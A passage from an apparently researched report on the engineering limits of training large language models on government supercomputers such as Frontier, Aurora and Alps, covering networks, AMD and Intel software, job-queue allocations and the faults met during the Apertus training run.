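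The time for an all-reduce follows from the bandwidth. Suppose each GPU holds 2 GB of gradients, as in an 8-billion-parameter model cut into eight pipeline stages. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends almost twice that amount:

2 × 2 GB ÷ 25 GB/s = 0.16 seconds

A Frontier half-module would take 0.32 seconds and a B200 0.08. These are minimum times, because the formula leaves out the short delay before each message and any competition from other traffic. Averaging that takes 0.16 seconds adds under 1 percent to a 20-second training step, but if a step takes half a second, the GPUs may spend a quarter of their time on averaging, unless the software can overlap it with other work.

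### The Oak Ridge test of a trillion-parameter model

Dash and colleagues studied how best to combine the three kinds of parallelism on Frontier. They adapted the training program Megatron-DeepSpeed to the machine's AMD chips and first tested it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Speed fell as they sliced each layer across more of the GPUs in one node, so they did not slice layers across nodes. They then used a program to search for the best settings for a 175-billion-parameter model, running trials of up to 20 minutes on 128 nodes. Many trials ran out of memory, especially early on. Micro-batch size affected speed the most, followed by the number of slices per layer and the number of pipeline stages, and the sharded optimiser affected it the least.

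With the best settings, they measured three models:

| Parameters | Share of peak speed | Speed per half-module | Largest scaling test | Weak scaling | Strong scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 38.38% | 73.5 teraflop/s | none | none | none |
| 175 billion | 36.14% | 69.2 teraflop/s | 1,024 half-modules (128 nodes) | 100% | 89.93% |
| 1 trillion | 31.96% | 61.2 teraflop/s | 3,072 half-modules (384 nodes) | 100% | 87.05% |

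In *weak scaling*, the work grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, and efficiency is 100 percent if each step takes as long as before. In *strong scaling*, the total work stays the same, so doubling the number of GPUs should halve the time. This is harder because each GPU has less to compute between messages.

The largest model needed at least 14 TB of memory, and a copy on 64 nodes had about 33 TB available. The true minimum is probably higher than 14 TB, because Dash and colleagues count one running average of past gradients per parameter and the usual optimiser keeps two. Dash and Wang count both but store the gradients in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and get 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

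The 100 percent weak-scaling efficiency is poor evidence of a fast network, because a network several times slower would also have scored close to 100 percent. The batch grew with the number of copies, up to 9,600 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 19.7 million tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, one step took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take 3,072 half-modules about ten minutes at the measured speed. Each half-module held about 2 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 4 GB in 16-bit numbers or 8 GB in 32-bit, so the network needed only about a second to average them.

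On the whole machine, this recipe would fail for a different reason, its batch size. Frontier has room for 154 copies of the model, and at 1,600 sequences each they would process about 500 million tokens per step. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with more than 16 million. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the gradient estimate, so most of the extra computing is wasted, and Dash and colleagues warn that training can even diverge. If the batch stayed at 16 million tokens, each copy would get about 52 sequences per step, too few to fill 64 pipeline stages, and the nodes would be idle more than half the time.

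Engineers could shorten the pipeline by splitting each layer across several nodes, but the frequent all-reduces of tensor parallelism would then cross links at 12.5 GB/s per half-module instead of 50 GB/s or more. The network starts to limit a dense model at this point, because spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each one with less work between messages.

### Did Oak Ridge train a trillion-parameter model?

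The trillion-parameter run lasted ten steps. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, the training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, and the team did not try to finish a model. The example run of 20 trillion tokens would need 200,000 times as much text and take about 20 years on the same 384 nodes. Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough" and said they had left about 70 percent of Frontier's computing power "on the floor".

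Many reports said that Oak Ridge had trained a trillion-parameter model. Glenn Lockwood, who had recently taken a job in AI systems design, disagreed in a blog post, *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*. He wrote that the team had only pushed some data through the model to measure speed, and had no finished model to compare with GPT or Llama. He also thought the results would not surprise AI companies much, because their engineers already combined the same methods, but that the work was valuable for showing outside researchers how to efficiently use a machine without Nvidia hardware.

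The evidence does not fully support Lockwood's other conclusion, that a Slingshot dragonfly network is as capable as a fat-tree network built with InfiniBand, the Nvidia technology used in many AI clusters. The test ran on 384 nodes with ten-minute steps, which put little strain on the network.

Reports also overstated how much of Frontier the test used. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the team used 3,072 of the machine's 37,888 GPUs, which would be 8 percent. But Dash and colleagues count each half-module as a GPU, as they explain in a footnote, while the 37,888 figure counts whole modules. The test used 384 of about 9,400 nodes, or 4 percent.

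### Larger tests of dense models

Singh and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, wrote a training program called AxoNN that splits each layer's matrices along three directions at once, predicts which arrangement of GPUs will send data fastest, and computes while messages are in transit. On 8,192 half-modules of Frontier, this overlap alone cut the time per step by 22 percent. The work made them finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, according to UMIACS's *UMD Team Is Finalist for Prestigious ACM Gordon Bell Prize*.

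Their weak-scaling tests are more demanding than those of Dash and colleagues because they made the model larger as they added GPUs and kept the batch at a realistic 16.8 million tokens. The table gives the speed of each test relative to a smaller test on the same machine, which used 512 GPUs on Frontier and Perlmutter and 1,024 on Alps.

| Machine | GPUs | Share of machine | Parameters | Efficiency against the smaller test | Share of peak |
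|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8,192 half-modules | 10% | 80 billion | 88% | 36% |
| Frontier | 16,384 half-modules | 21% | 160 billion | 79% | 32% |
| Frontier | 32,768 half-modules | 42% | 320 billion | 54% | 22% |
| Perlmutter | 4,096 | 57% | 40 billion | about 96% | 49% |
| Alps | 6,144 | 57% | 60 billion | 77% | 23% |

Efficiency on Frontier held up well to about a tenth of the machine and then fell quickly. By the rule of six, a step took about 12.5 seconds on 512 half-modules and 23 seconds on 32,768, although each half-module did the same amount of arithmetic. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to growing communication overhead. Their largest test reached 1.38 exaflop/s on 4,096 nodes. These tests don't show how using the other 5,700 or so nodes would have changed the result, but the trend gives no reason to expect an improvement. A trillion-parameter model on all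 of Frontier would have about 13 million parameters per half-module, close to the 10 million in the largest test, so 22 percent is a better guide to the whole machine's efficiency than 32 percent.

These runs were also demonstrations, of ten steps each. The researchers projected how long full training runs on two trillion tokens would take. An 80-billion-parameter model would need 25.5 days on 8,192 half-modules. A model eight times as large would need 15 months, about 18 times as long, which works out to only about 12 percent of peak computing speed. A larger model therefore does not necessarily run more efficiently on a fixed part of the machine.

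The network accounts for only part of the missing speed. Singh and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a single half-module, with no messages to send, and got 65 percent of peak. An Nvidia A100 reached 90 percent in the same test. They also list an earlier result in which a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s ran at 52 percent of peak, against 32 percent for Dash and colleagues on the same number of half-modules. If a half-module multiplied matrices as efficiently as an A100, the 32 percent would become about 44, so more than half of the gap between 32 and 52 percent comes from the chip and its mathematical software.

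Some companies have kept more of their speed at large scale. In the same list, ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55 percent of peak on 12,288 A100s, with a 175-billion-parameter model and a batch of 12.5 million tokens. Google reached 45 percent on more than 50,000 of its TPU chips, but with a much smaller model and a batch of 417 million tokens. The Google test has the same weakness as the Oak Ridge one, since such a large batch gives each chip a lot of computation to do between messages.

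Weather forecasting is the field where AI training has come closest to the scale of a whole government machine. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne researchers and supercomputers contribute to four projects* reports that an Argonne-supported team that built an AI model for longer-range forecasts was a finalist for the 2025 Gordon Bell prizes, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell Prize finalists* identifies the model as AERIS. Its developers reported about 95 percent weak-scaling efficiency on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. So Aurora's Slingshot network can support a training job across nearly the whole machine if the traffic suits it. AERIS computes attention within small windows of the map, which keeps much of the traffic local. A language model relates each token to all the earlier ones in the passage, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

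### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts needs a fourth method, *expert parallelism*, which puts different experts on different GPUs. The GPUs send each token to its chosen experts and then send the results back. Both steps use an operation called all-to-all, in which every GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU. Each layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Unlike the traffic from averaging gradients, this traffic grows with the number of tokens processed, so a larger batch does not reduce it relative to the amount of computation.

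DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, illustrates how much data processors may have to exchange. It sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. Each token is then a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers, so eight copies take up about 115 kilobytes. Four such transfers in each of 61 layers come to 28 MB per token. If all of it had to leave the node, a Frontier half-module would need 2.2 milliseconds to send it. The arithmetic for one token, with 37 billion active parameters, takes about 3.6 milliseconds at the speed Dash and colleagues measured. Communication would then add about 60 percent to the time, even on a network with no congestion.

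Real runs have been worse. In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a 545-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 1,024 half-modules of Frontier. Together, the GPUs reached 10.4 petaflop/s, about 5 percent of peak. Above 256 half-modules, some all-to-all operations took more than ten times as long as the average, which the researchers attribute to longer routes and congestion from other users' jobs. Their program already removed some redundant traffic. Older programs send a separate copy of a token over the slow links to each of its experts, even when several are on the same node, and up to 75 percent of the copies were redundant. *X-MoE* sends one copy to the node and duplicates it on arrival, which halved the time for traffic between nodes in a test on 32 half-modules.

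Dash and Wang's program, Piper, changes the layout instead. It uses pipeline parallelism to give each small group of GPUs only a few layers, so the experts of one layer fit on a single node or on the four nodes that share a switch. The all-to-all traffic then stays on short, fast links, and only the output of each group of layers travels further. Dash and Wang also wrote an all-to-all operation that follows the dragonfly layout. On 16 or more nodes it was up to nine times as fast as AMD's version, and on fewer nodes it was about as fast. With 1,024 half-modules, Piper ran a model with 1.7 trillion parameters at 33 teraflop/s per half-module, or 17 percent of peak. That was 73 percent of its efficiency on 64 half-modules.

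Intel researchers Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar solution in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*. They tested a model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Each of Aurora's GPUs consists of two tiles, which programs treat as separate GPUs, so a node has 12 tiles. The team spread each layer's experts over the 12 tiles of one node and used eight nodes for each copy of the model. Sending every token to all 12 tiles was faster than sending each only where it was needed, because Intel's software handled the regular pattern better. Training on 12,288 tiles was about 90 percent as efficient as on 384, but 12,288 tiles is only a tenth of the machine, and the batch grew with the number of tiles.

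The network therefore limits mixtures of experts sooner than dense models, and the size of the effect depends largely on whether the job queue gives a team nodes that are close together. Hardware such as an NVL72 rack can also help, because a layer's experts can be spread over its 72 GPUs while all of this traffic stays on the fast links. Lux, one of DOE's new AI machines, connects its nodes by Ethernet.

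Mixtures of experts can still be the better choice for Frontier because they need much less arithmetic. With an eighth of its parameters active, the trillion-parameter example would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Frontier would need about 68 days at Piper's 17 percent of peak, compared with 420 days for the dense model at 22 percent of peak. However, Dash and Wang measured that 17 percent on 128 nodes, and a run on the whole machine would use 77 times as many.

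## Does AI training software work on AMD and Intel processors?

AI training software works on AMD and Intel processors, but it takes more engineering than on Nvidia's chips and is often slower. Most software for training language models was first written for Nvidia GPUs, while Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel ones. Several teams have trained models on AMD hardware, and on single nodes AMD's speed now comes close to Nvidia's. There is less evidence for Aurora, and in 2024 Intel began winding down the line of GPUs that Aurora uses.

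### From the training script to the chip

A researcher writes a training script in Python, and several layers of software turn it into work for the GPUs. At the top, a *training framework* splits the model across GPUs. Two common frameworks are Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which many teams combine as Megatron-DeepSpeed. The framework runs on PyTorch, an open-source library that supplies neural network building blocks and computes gradients. PyTorch passes each operation to a *kernel*, a small program that runs on the GPU. A compiler translates kernels into instructions for a particular chip, and a communication library handles all-reduces and other exchanges between GPUs.

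Each chip maker has its own version of the lower layers:

| Layer | Nvidia (CUDA) | AMD (ROCm) | Intel (oneAPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language for writing kernels | CUDA | HIP | SYCL |
| Libraries of matrix kernels | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt | oneMKL, oneDNN |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL | oneCCL |

A script that uses only PyTorch's standard operations can move between chip makers with few changes. Moving code is harder when a framework bypasses PyTorch for speed. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed include kernels written in CUDA and use Nvidia add-ons such as APEX, a library for mixing number formats. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the comparisons between tokens, also began as CUDA code.

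### Porting the software to Frontier

Dash and colleagues had to port Megatron-DeepSpeed before they could run their trillion-parameter test. HIP is similar enough to CUDA that the hipify tool could translate the CUDA kernels. DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its kernels when a training job starts, which failed on ROCm, so the team compiled them all in advance and turned that feature off. AMD's developers helped them get a ROCm version of APEX. They also adapted FlashAttention using kernels from an AMD library, which made training up to 30 percent faster than with the ordinary attention code. *FinGPT* (2023) describes a similar port to Finland's LUMI, which has the same MI250X chips. The port was used to train Finnish language models on up to 192 nodes.

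A ported program can run correctly and still be very slow in places. AMD's matrix library has separate routines, called kernels, for multiplying two matrices as they are and for multiplying them when one is transposed (its rows and columns swapped). In a 320-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues found that one of the transposed kernels reached only 6 percent of peak speed, while the other multiplications reached 55 percent. They changed their program to time every variant during the first training step and keep the fastest, which cut the computing time per step from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. In smaller models the same change saved only 2 to 4 percent, so a small test might not have revealed the problem. Training with Megatron-LM was also unstable on Frontier, and the team switched to a different code base there.

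Communication between nodes caused the most trouble. RCCL, AMD's communication library, needs a plug-in to use Frontier's Slingshot network at an acceptable speed. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 3.5-billion-parameter model on Frontier with this plug-in. With the settings that gave good bandwidth, jobs on more than 128 to 256 nodes kept hanging. After much trial and error, the team wrote their own code for averaging gradients, which sent data in pieces of exactly 64 MB, and the job then ran on 512 nodes. AMD's software is probably only part of the problem, because Singh and colleagues used the same kind of plug-in with Nvidia's NCCL on Perlmutter and Alps, and Alps has also had driver and library faults.

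On a single node, Geiping and colleagues reached 109 teraflop/s per half-module, or 57 percent of peak. The fastest matrix multiplication they achieved on the chip ran at 125 teraflop/s, so their training code had little room left to improve. Singh and colleagues had measured the same speed with an older version of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, which suggests that the updates had not made the chip's best kernels faster.

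That ceiling also limits the speedup possible from better software. If every half-module on Frontier ran at 125 teraflop/s and lost no time to network communication, the trillion-parameter example would still take about 141 days, a third of the 420 days estimated above.

### El Capitan's generation of AMD chips

Most of the published evidence is about AMD's MI300X, which companies buy for AI and which belongs to the same generation as El Capitan's MI300A. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Zyphra, working with IBM and AMD, used MI300X GPUs to train ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, 760 million of them active.

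They used a heavily modified copy of Megatron-LM. ROCm offers two matrix libraries with many algorithms in each, so they timed the algorithms on a wide range of matrix shapes and stored the fastest for each shape in tables that the training program looks up. They also wrote their own HIP kernels for the optimiser and chose layer dimensions to suit the chip, as Geiping and colleagues had done with the width of their model on Frontier. A model designed for Nvidia's chips would not necessarily have dimensions that suit AMD's.

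Most training software also assumes that GPUs in a node exchange data through a central switch, as Nvidia's do, so that any two of them can use the full bandwidth. AMD's MI300X GPUs connect to each other directly, and a group of *n* GPUs gets only

(*n* − 1) × 64 GB/s

per GPU. All eight GPUs in a node together get about 450 GB/s each, but a pair gets 64. Anthony and colleagues therefore recommend splitting work across all eight GPUs or not at all. MI300X nodes at least have enough memory, 192 GB per GPU, that ZAYA1 needed no tensor or pipeline parallelism.

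*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model that AMD trained on its own MI300X and MI325X GPUs. AMD used Primus, its open-source training framework, which builds on Megatron-LM. For reinforcement learning, it used a separate open-source program that pairs a Megatron-LM trainer with copies of the model that generate answers. Open-source software for AMD chips therefore now covers post-training as well as pretraining.

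A team on El Capitan could reuse many of these kernels but would have to adapt the rest, because the MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, the nodes have four chips instead of eight, and the network is Slingshot.

### Aurora and the end of Intel's GPU line

Aurora's software had a late start. The 2015 plan for Argonne's machine called for an Intel accelerator called Knights Hill, which Intel cancelled. Its replacement, the Max Series GPU (code-named Ponte Vecchio), arrived about two years late, partly because of manufacturing problems, according to CRN's *Intel To Sunset First-Gen Max Series GPU To Focus On Gaudi*. InsideHPC's *Intel Provides Aurora Update as Argonne Developers Use Intel Xe-HP GPUs* reported that Argonne's developers worked on a different Intel GPU while they waited. Argonne deployed Aurora in 2024. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) describes the Max Series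 as Intel's first discrete GPU aimed mainly at data centres, so Intel had no earlier generation of AI users to find faults in its software.

Intel had already cancelled the GPU's planned successor, Rialto Bridge, in March 2023. In May 2024 ServeTheHome reported that Intel had stopped selling the GPU for new clusters, and described it as "more in a support phase". Intel said it would concentrate on its Gaudi accelerators and a future GPU, Falcon Shores, which it later decided not to sell.

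Intel continued software support for its Max Series GPUs after sales stopped. *Aurora* (2025), a paper on the machine's design, says that PyTorch runs natively on its GPUs, using oneDNN and oneMKL for kernels and oneCCL for communication. Intel first supported its GPUs through a separate add-on, the Intel Extension for PyTorch, then moved that support into PyTorch itself. It announced that PyTorch 2.5 supported the Max Series months after the reports that it was winding down the GPU. In 2025 its engineers added features for training across many Max Series GPUs, including a built-in link to oneCCL and PyTorch's own method of sharding a model's parameters, according to a status report by Intel (2026).

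Intel scheduled the add-on's end of life for the end of March 2026 and told users to switch to PyTorch directly. Some Aurora programs will need changes as a result. *Multiscale light-matter dynamics in quantum materials* (2025), for example, describes an Aurora simulation whose neural-network part was built on the add-on. New programs should be easier to maintain, because the code for Intel's GPUs is now part of standard PyTorch.

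The bigger risk is that Intel's engineers will spend their time on other chips. Their plans for 2026 include support for the next generation of Intel GPUs and production-ready support for vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running trained models. They also plan to support DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, but only if the underlying Intel libraries allow it. Vooturi and colleagues, who trained a mixture-of-experts model on a tenth of Aurora, work for Intel, and an outside team might not have done as well. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Aurora among the machines that support the Genesis Mission, so DOE will need working software for it for some time.

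### Speed per GPU as a share of peak

The fairest comparison comes from Singh and colleagues, who ran the same program and 10-billion-parameter model on three machines, using 1,024 GPUs on each. The other rows come from different programs and models. All shares are percentages of peak FP16 or BF16 performance, excluding the doubling that vendors often claim for matrices in which half the numbers are zero.

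| Test | Chip | GPUs | Teraflop/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Nvidia A100 (Perlmutter) | 1,024 | 193 | 62% |
| Singh and colleagues | AMD MI250X half-module (Frontier) | 1,024 | 75 | 39% |
| Singh and colleagues | Nvidia GH200 (Alps) | 1,024 | 303 | 31% |
| Geiping and colleagues | AMD MI250X half-module (Frontier) | 8 | 109 | 57% |
| Geiping and colleagues | AMD MI250X half-module (Frontier) | 4,096 | 52 to 64 | 27 to 33% |
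| *Sarus Suite* | probably Nvidia GH200 | 8 to 1,024 | about 630 | about 64% |

In the test by Singh and colleagues, the AMD chip reached a larger share of its peak speed than the GH200 did, although the GH200 is newer and was four times as fast per GPU. But their program probably did not make good use of the GH200. *Sarus Suite* (2026), a study of software for packaging programs on supercomputers, measured about 630 teraflop/s per GPU with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and an 8-billion-parameter model. If the chips were GH200s, as the speed and the four GPUs per node suggest, Megatron-LM ran twice as fast on them as the program Singh and colleagues used. These were short tests that used artificial data and saved nothing to disk, so a real run would be somewhat slower.

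On a single node, AMD can nearly match Nvidia's training speed. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on nodes from each maker, and its results imply that the AMD node was about 3 percent slower on one and 8 percent slower on the other. AMD's chips may still have used a smaller share of their peak performance. The MI300X has a BF16 peak of 1,307 teraflop/s, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), about a third more than the H100's 989. If the test compared those two chips, equal speed would mean that AMD's software used about a quarter less of its chip's peak than Nvidia's did.

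Comparable figures for Intel's Max 1550 are hard to find. The nearest substitute is the HPL-MxP benchmark, where Aurora reaches about 36 percent of its estimated FP16 peak, half the share Frontier reaches of its own. HPL-MxP is a poor guide to training speed, so Aurora's training speed is the least certain among the DOE machines.

### Chips without FP8

Current training recipes increasingly use FP8. DeepSeek, for instance, did most of the matrix multiplication for training DeepSeek-V3 in that format. Frontier's MI250X has no FP8 units. Byrne's *Ponte Vecchio GPUs Top Expectations* lists INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), BF16 and FP32 as the formats for the matrix units of Aurora's GPU. Intel says its PyTorch software supports FP8 on its GPUs, but Aurora's chips would presumably store numbers in FP8 and convert them to a longer format for the arithmetic, which saves memory but not computing time.

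A team can run an FP8 recipe in BF16 without harming the model, since BF16 is more precise, but the team loses the extra speed. Even on El Capitan, where FP8 doubles peak speed, training speeds up by less than that because only the matrix multiplications run faster. If they take 70 percent of each training step, doubling their speed shortens the step by 35 percent.

The lack of FP8 also means that models released in that format need more memory to run. DeepSeek released V3 in FP8, so its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, which fits on two Frontier nodes. Converted to BF16, they take up 1.34 TB and need three nodes.

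So far, published AMD training recipes have not required FP8, which older chips lack. Both ZAYA1 and Instella-MoE used BF16, although the MI300X has FP8 units.

### Has the gap closed?

Anthony and colleagues trained a model on AMD chips that performs about as well as Google's Gemma3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They conclude that AMD's hardware, network and software are mature enough for competitive large-scale pretraining. Some of the researchers were AMD employees, but the result is still good evidence that a whole pretraining run works on AMD chips.

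ZAYA1 is weaker evidence about frontier-scale training. It has 760 million active parameters and trained on about 14 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP at six FLOP per active parameter per token. That is about 1,500 times less than 10^26 FLOP, the level Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under. The project also needed engineers who could write GPU kernels and modify Megatron-LM, and few university groups or government laboratories have many such engineers.

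Age only partly explains why AI software works less well on some government chips. Nvidia's A100 is older than AMD's MI250X and Intel's Max 1550, yet it reached the largest share of its peak performance in the tests by Singh and colleagues, using a 2022 version of PyTorch. Nvidia's software was already good when the A100 was new, and so many people used it that others fixed what was missing. Far fewer AI developers use the MI250X or the Max 1550.

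Laboratories can keep an old machine useful by keeping software versions that work on it. This is enough for a model of a familiar design, but new designs need new kernels. The HIP kernels that Zyphra wrote for its optimiser could probably be compiled for Frontier, but Zyphra's tables of the fastest matrix algorithms apply only to the MI300X, so someone at Oak Ridge would have to repeat the measurements. Lux has newer AMD chips, so it will benefit more from the tuning that AMD and its customers are doing for recent hardware. Aurora will probably benefit least from outside work, because Intel, the only company with a strong reason to tune software for Aurora's GPUs, no longer sells them.

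## Can a shared machine with a job queue carry a training run that lasts months?

A shared scientific supercomputer can carry a training run for months, as the Swiss machine Alps did in 2025 for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The run needed special priority in the queue, repairs to the system software and, on average, about a quarter of the machine's GPUs. The run took only about a fifteenth of 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. A run of 10^26 FLOP on Frontier would need far more time than DOE's programmes give any one project. It would also lose more of that time to hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of GPUs grows.

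### What an award buys

DOE measures machine time in node-hours, so a job that runs on 1,000 nodes for 12 hours uses 12,000 node-hours. INCITE awards up to 60 percent of the time on each machine. DOE's second yearly competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), awards 10 to 30 percent, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. The facilities' directors can also grant time, for instance to teams that need to test their programs before they apply to INCITE.

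For 2026, 143 teams asked INCITE for more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 of them won awards (OLCF, 2026). INCITE expects to give each winner between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, and tells teams that want more to make a detailed case and talk to its managers first. One large 2026 award gave a nuclear physics project led by Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge 1 million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora (INCITE, 2026), or about four days of Frontier's full capacity and five of Aurora's. ALCC awards are similar in size. The Department of Energy (2025) announced over 38 million node-hours for 56 projects, an average of about 680,000.

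The next table compares these amounts with the trillion-parameter training run from the earlier sections, counting 9,856 nodes on Frontier. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* gives the ALCC total.

| | Frontier node-hours | Days of the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usual INCITE award | 0.5 to 2 million | 2 to 8.5 |
| Trillion-parameter mixture of experts, at 17% of peak | 16 million | 68 |
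| All ALCC awards on Frontier, 2026–27 | 20 million | 85 |
| All INCITE awards on Frontier in a year | at most 52 million | at most 219 |
| Trillion-parameter dense model, at 32% of peak | 68 million | 288 |
| The same model at 22% of peak | 99 million | 420 |

An award of 2 million node-hours equals 8 million MI250X module-hours. At 32 percent of peak, the dense model would need 272 million module-hours, and a run the size of Grok 4 would need about 1.1 billion. The dense model would need more than INCITE's entire yearly share of Frontier. Even the mixture-of-experts model would need eight times the top of the usual award range.

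INCITE is also slow to start. Applications for 2027 closed in June 2026, the managers planned to announce awards in November, and projects start in January. Multi-year awards are also reviewed every year. That timetable suits simulations better than a model that has to be near the frontier when it is finished. DOE would have to decide separately to set aside most of a machine for a frontier-scale run, and dozens of science projects would lose their time on it.

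### The queue and its time limits

Frontier, Alps and many other supercomputers run their job queues with a program called Slurm. Users request a number of nodes and a length of time for each job. Slurm starts the job when enough nodes are free and ends it when the time is up, even if the work is unfinished. While a large job waits for nodes, Slurm runs short, small jobs on the idle ones.

Frontier has a mandate to run large jobs, so Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives them a head start. A job for most of the machine enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days:

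| Nodes requested | Longest job | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645 or more | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882 to 5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 184 to 1,881 | 12 hours | none |
| 92 to 183 | 6 hours | none |
| 1 to 91 | 2 hours | none |

A separate queue allows 24 hours, but only for jobs of up to 64 nodes. A three-month training run on thousands of nodes would have to be split into about 180 consecutive 12-hour jobs. The program would have to save its state before each job ended and load it again in the next. If loading takes half an hour, it would use about 4 percent of the time. Waiting for nodes could add much more, and if each job waited 12 hours, the run would take six months.

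A team can shorten the gaps between jobs by submitting several in advance and telling Slurm to run them one after another, although Frontier lets only four jobs per user compete for nodes at a time. Slurm can also warn a program a few minutes before its time runs out so that it can save. A team may ask the staff for longer jobs, higher priority or a reservation, which sets aside nodes for its use. Oak Ridge suggests reservations for occasions such as a live demonstration at a conference. It charges the project for the whole reserved period and cancels the reservation if activity stays below half for more than 30 minutes. A training run stopped overnight by a fault could therefore lose its nodes.

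Exceeding the allocation is a poor way to keep a long training run going. Once a project has used its full allocation, Slurm treats its jobs as if they had been submitted 30 days later. Above 125 percent of the allocation, the penalty rises to a year, and the project may run only three jobs at a time.

### Three months of Apertus on Alps

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs Alps for many kinds of research, including climate and weather prediction. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL worked with CSCS to train the Apertus language models on it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the engineering work. Preparation began in 2024. Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for the 8-billion-parameter one, and the universities released both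 in early September.

The large model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in the main part of Alps. That works out to an average of roughly 2,800 GPUs. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second once the engineers had tuned the system. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is

723 × 6 × (70 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s

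or 31 percent of the chip's FP16 peak. Six million GPU-hours at this speed would cover about 15 trillion tokens and 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The same run would take about 3.7 million node-hours on Frontier at 32 percent of peak, nearly twice the top of INCITE's usual range.

Apertus also scaled well, reaching about 80 percent strong-scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. To get there, CSCS had to merge the many small all-reduces that carried gradients into fewer, larger ones, because each had its own start-up delay. It also changed how the program divided layers into pipeline stages, and it used an Nvidia setting that moves electrical power from the GPU's memory to its processor, because training is limited more by arithmetic than by memory speed.

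CSCS gave Apertus preferential access to Alps instead of making it compete in an ordinary queue. Alps runs software that divides the machine into separate logical clusters, and staff can move nodes from one to another. They gave Apertus more nodes as release deadlines approached, and guaranteed it a minimum number when other urgent work took most of the machine. They also gave its jobs special priority and longer time limits. Slurm ran the jobs one at a time in a chain, and each saved its state shortly before its time expired. A storm still interrupted the lake-water cooling, and teams preparing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize competed for the machine.

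### The faults and their repairs

In early production, the number of tokens processed per second varied widely between runs with identical settings, and jobs often crashed. Most of the causes were in the system software and storage.

One fault was in libfabric, the library that connects Nvidia's communication software to the Slingshot network. Slingshot sorts messages into traffic classes so that urgent ones do not wait behind bulk data. Libfabric sent one kind of control message in the default class, where congestion delayed it, so all-reduces slowed down as the job grew. The engineers found the fault by testing each type of communication at different scales. They worked with industry partners on the fix, which libfabric has included since version 2.2. Mismatched versions of libfabric and a related plug-in caused further instability, so the team settled on one tested combination.

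Another fault crashed whole nodes during long jobs. The GPU driver could trigger a race condition in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Race conditions are errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. A Linux developer had reported and patched this one in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps in 2025 still contained it. Instead of waiting for a new kernel, the engineers patched Nvidia's driver to use a corrected version of the faulty function.

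Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory. Because the GH200 joins CPU and GPU memory into a single pool, some of those copies ended up in the GPU's memory. Linux should have removed them when the GPU needed the space, but a defect in the kernel and driver prevented this, and training jobs ran out of memory on unpredictable nodes. CSCS cleared the copies before each job and rejected any node where the job could not use at least 90 percent of the GPU memory. The copies could still build up during a long job until Nvidia fixed the driver. CSCS also had to turn off a feature that automatically moved data between CPU and GPU memory, because it sent too many interrupts to some processor cores.

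The compiler crashes were harder to reproduce. An Nvidia library compiles some of the GPU kernels when a job starts, and it occasionally crashed. This was rare in small tests, but one crashed process stops the whole job, so large jobs almost never started. The team first suspected its own training program, but the crashes stopped after it built a software package with a newer version of the library.

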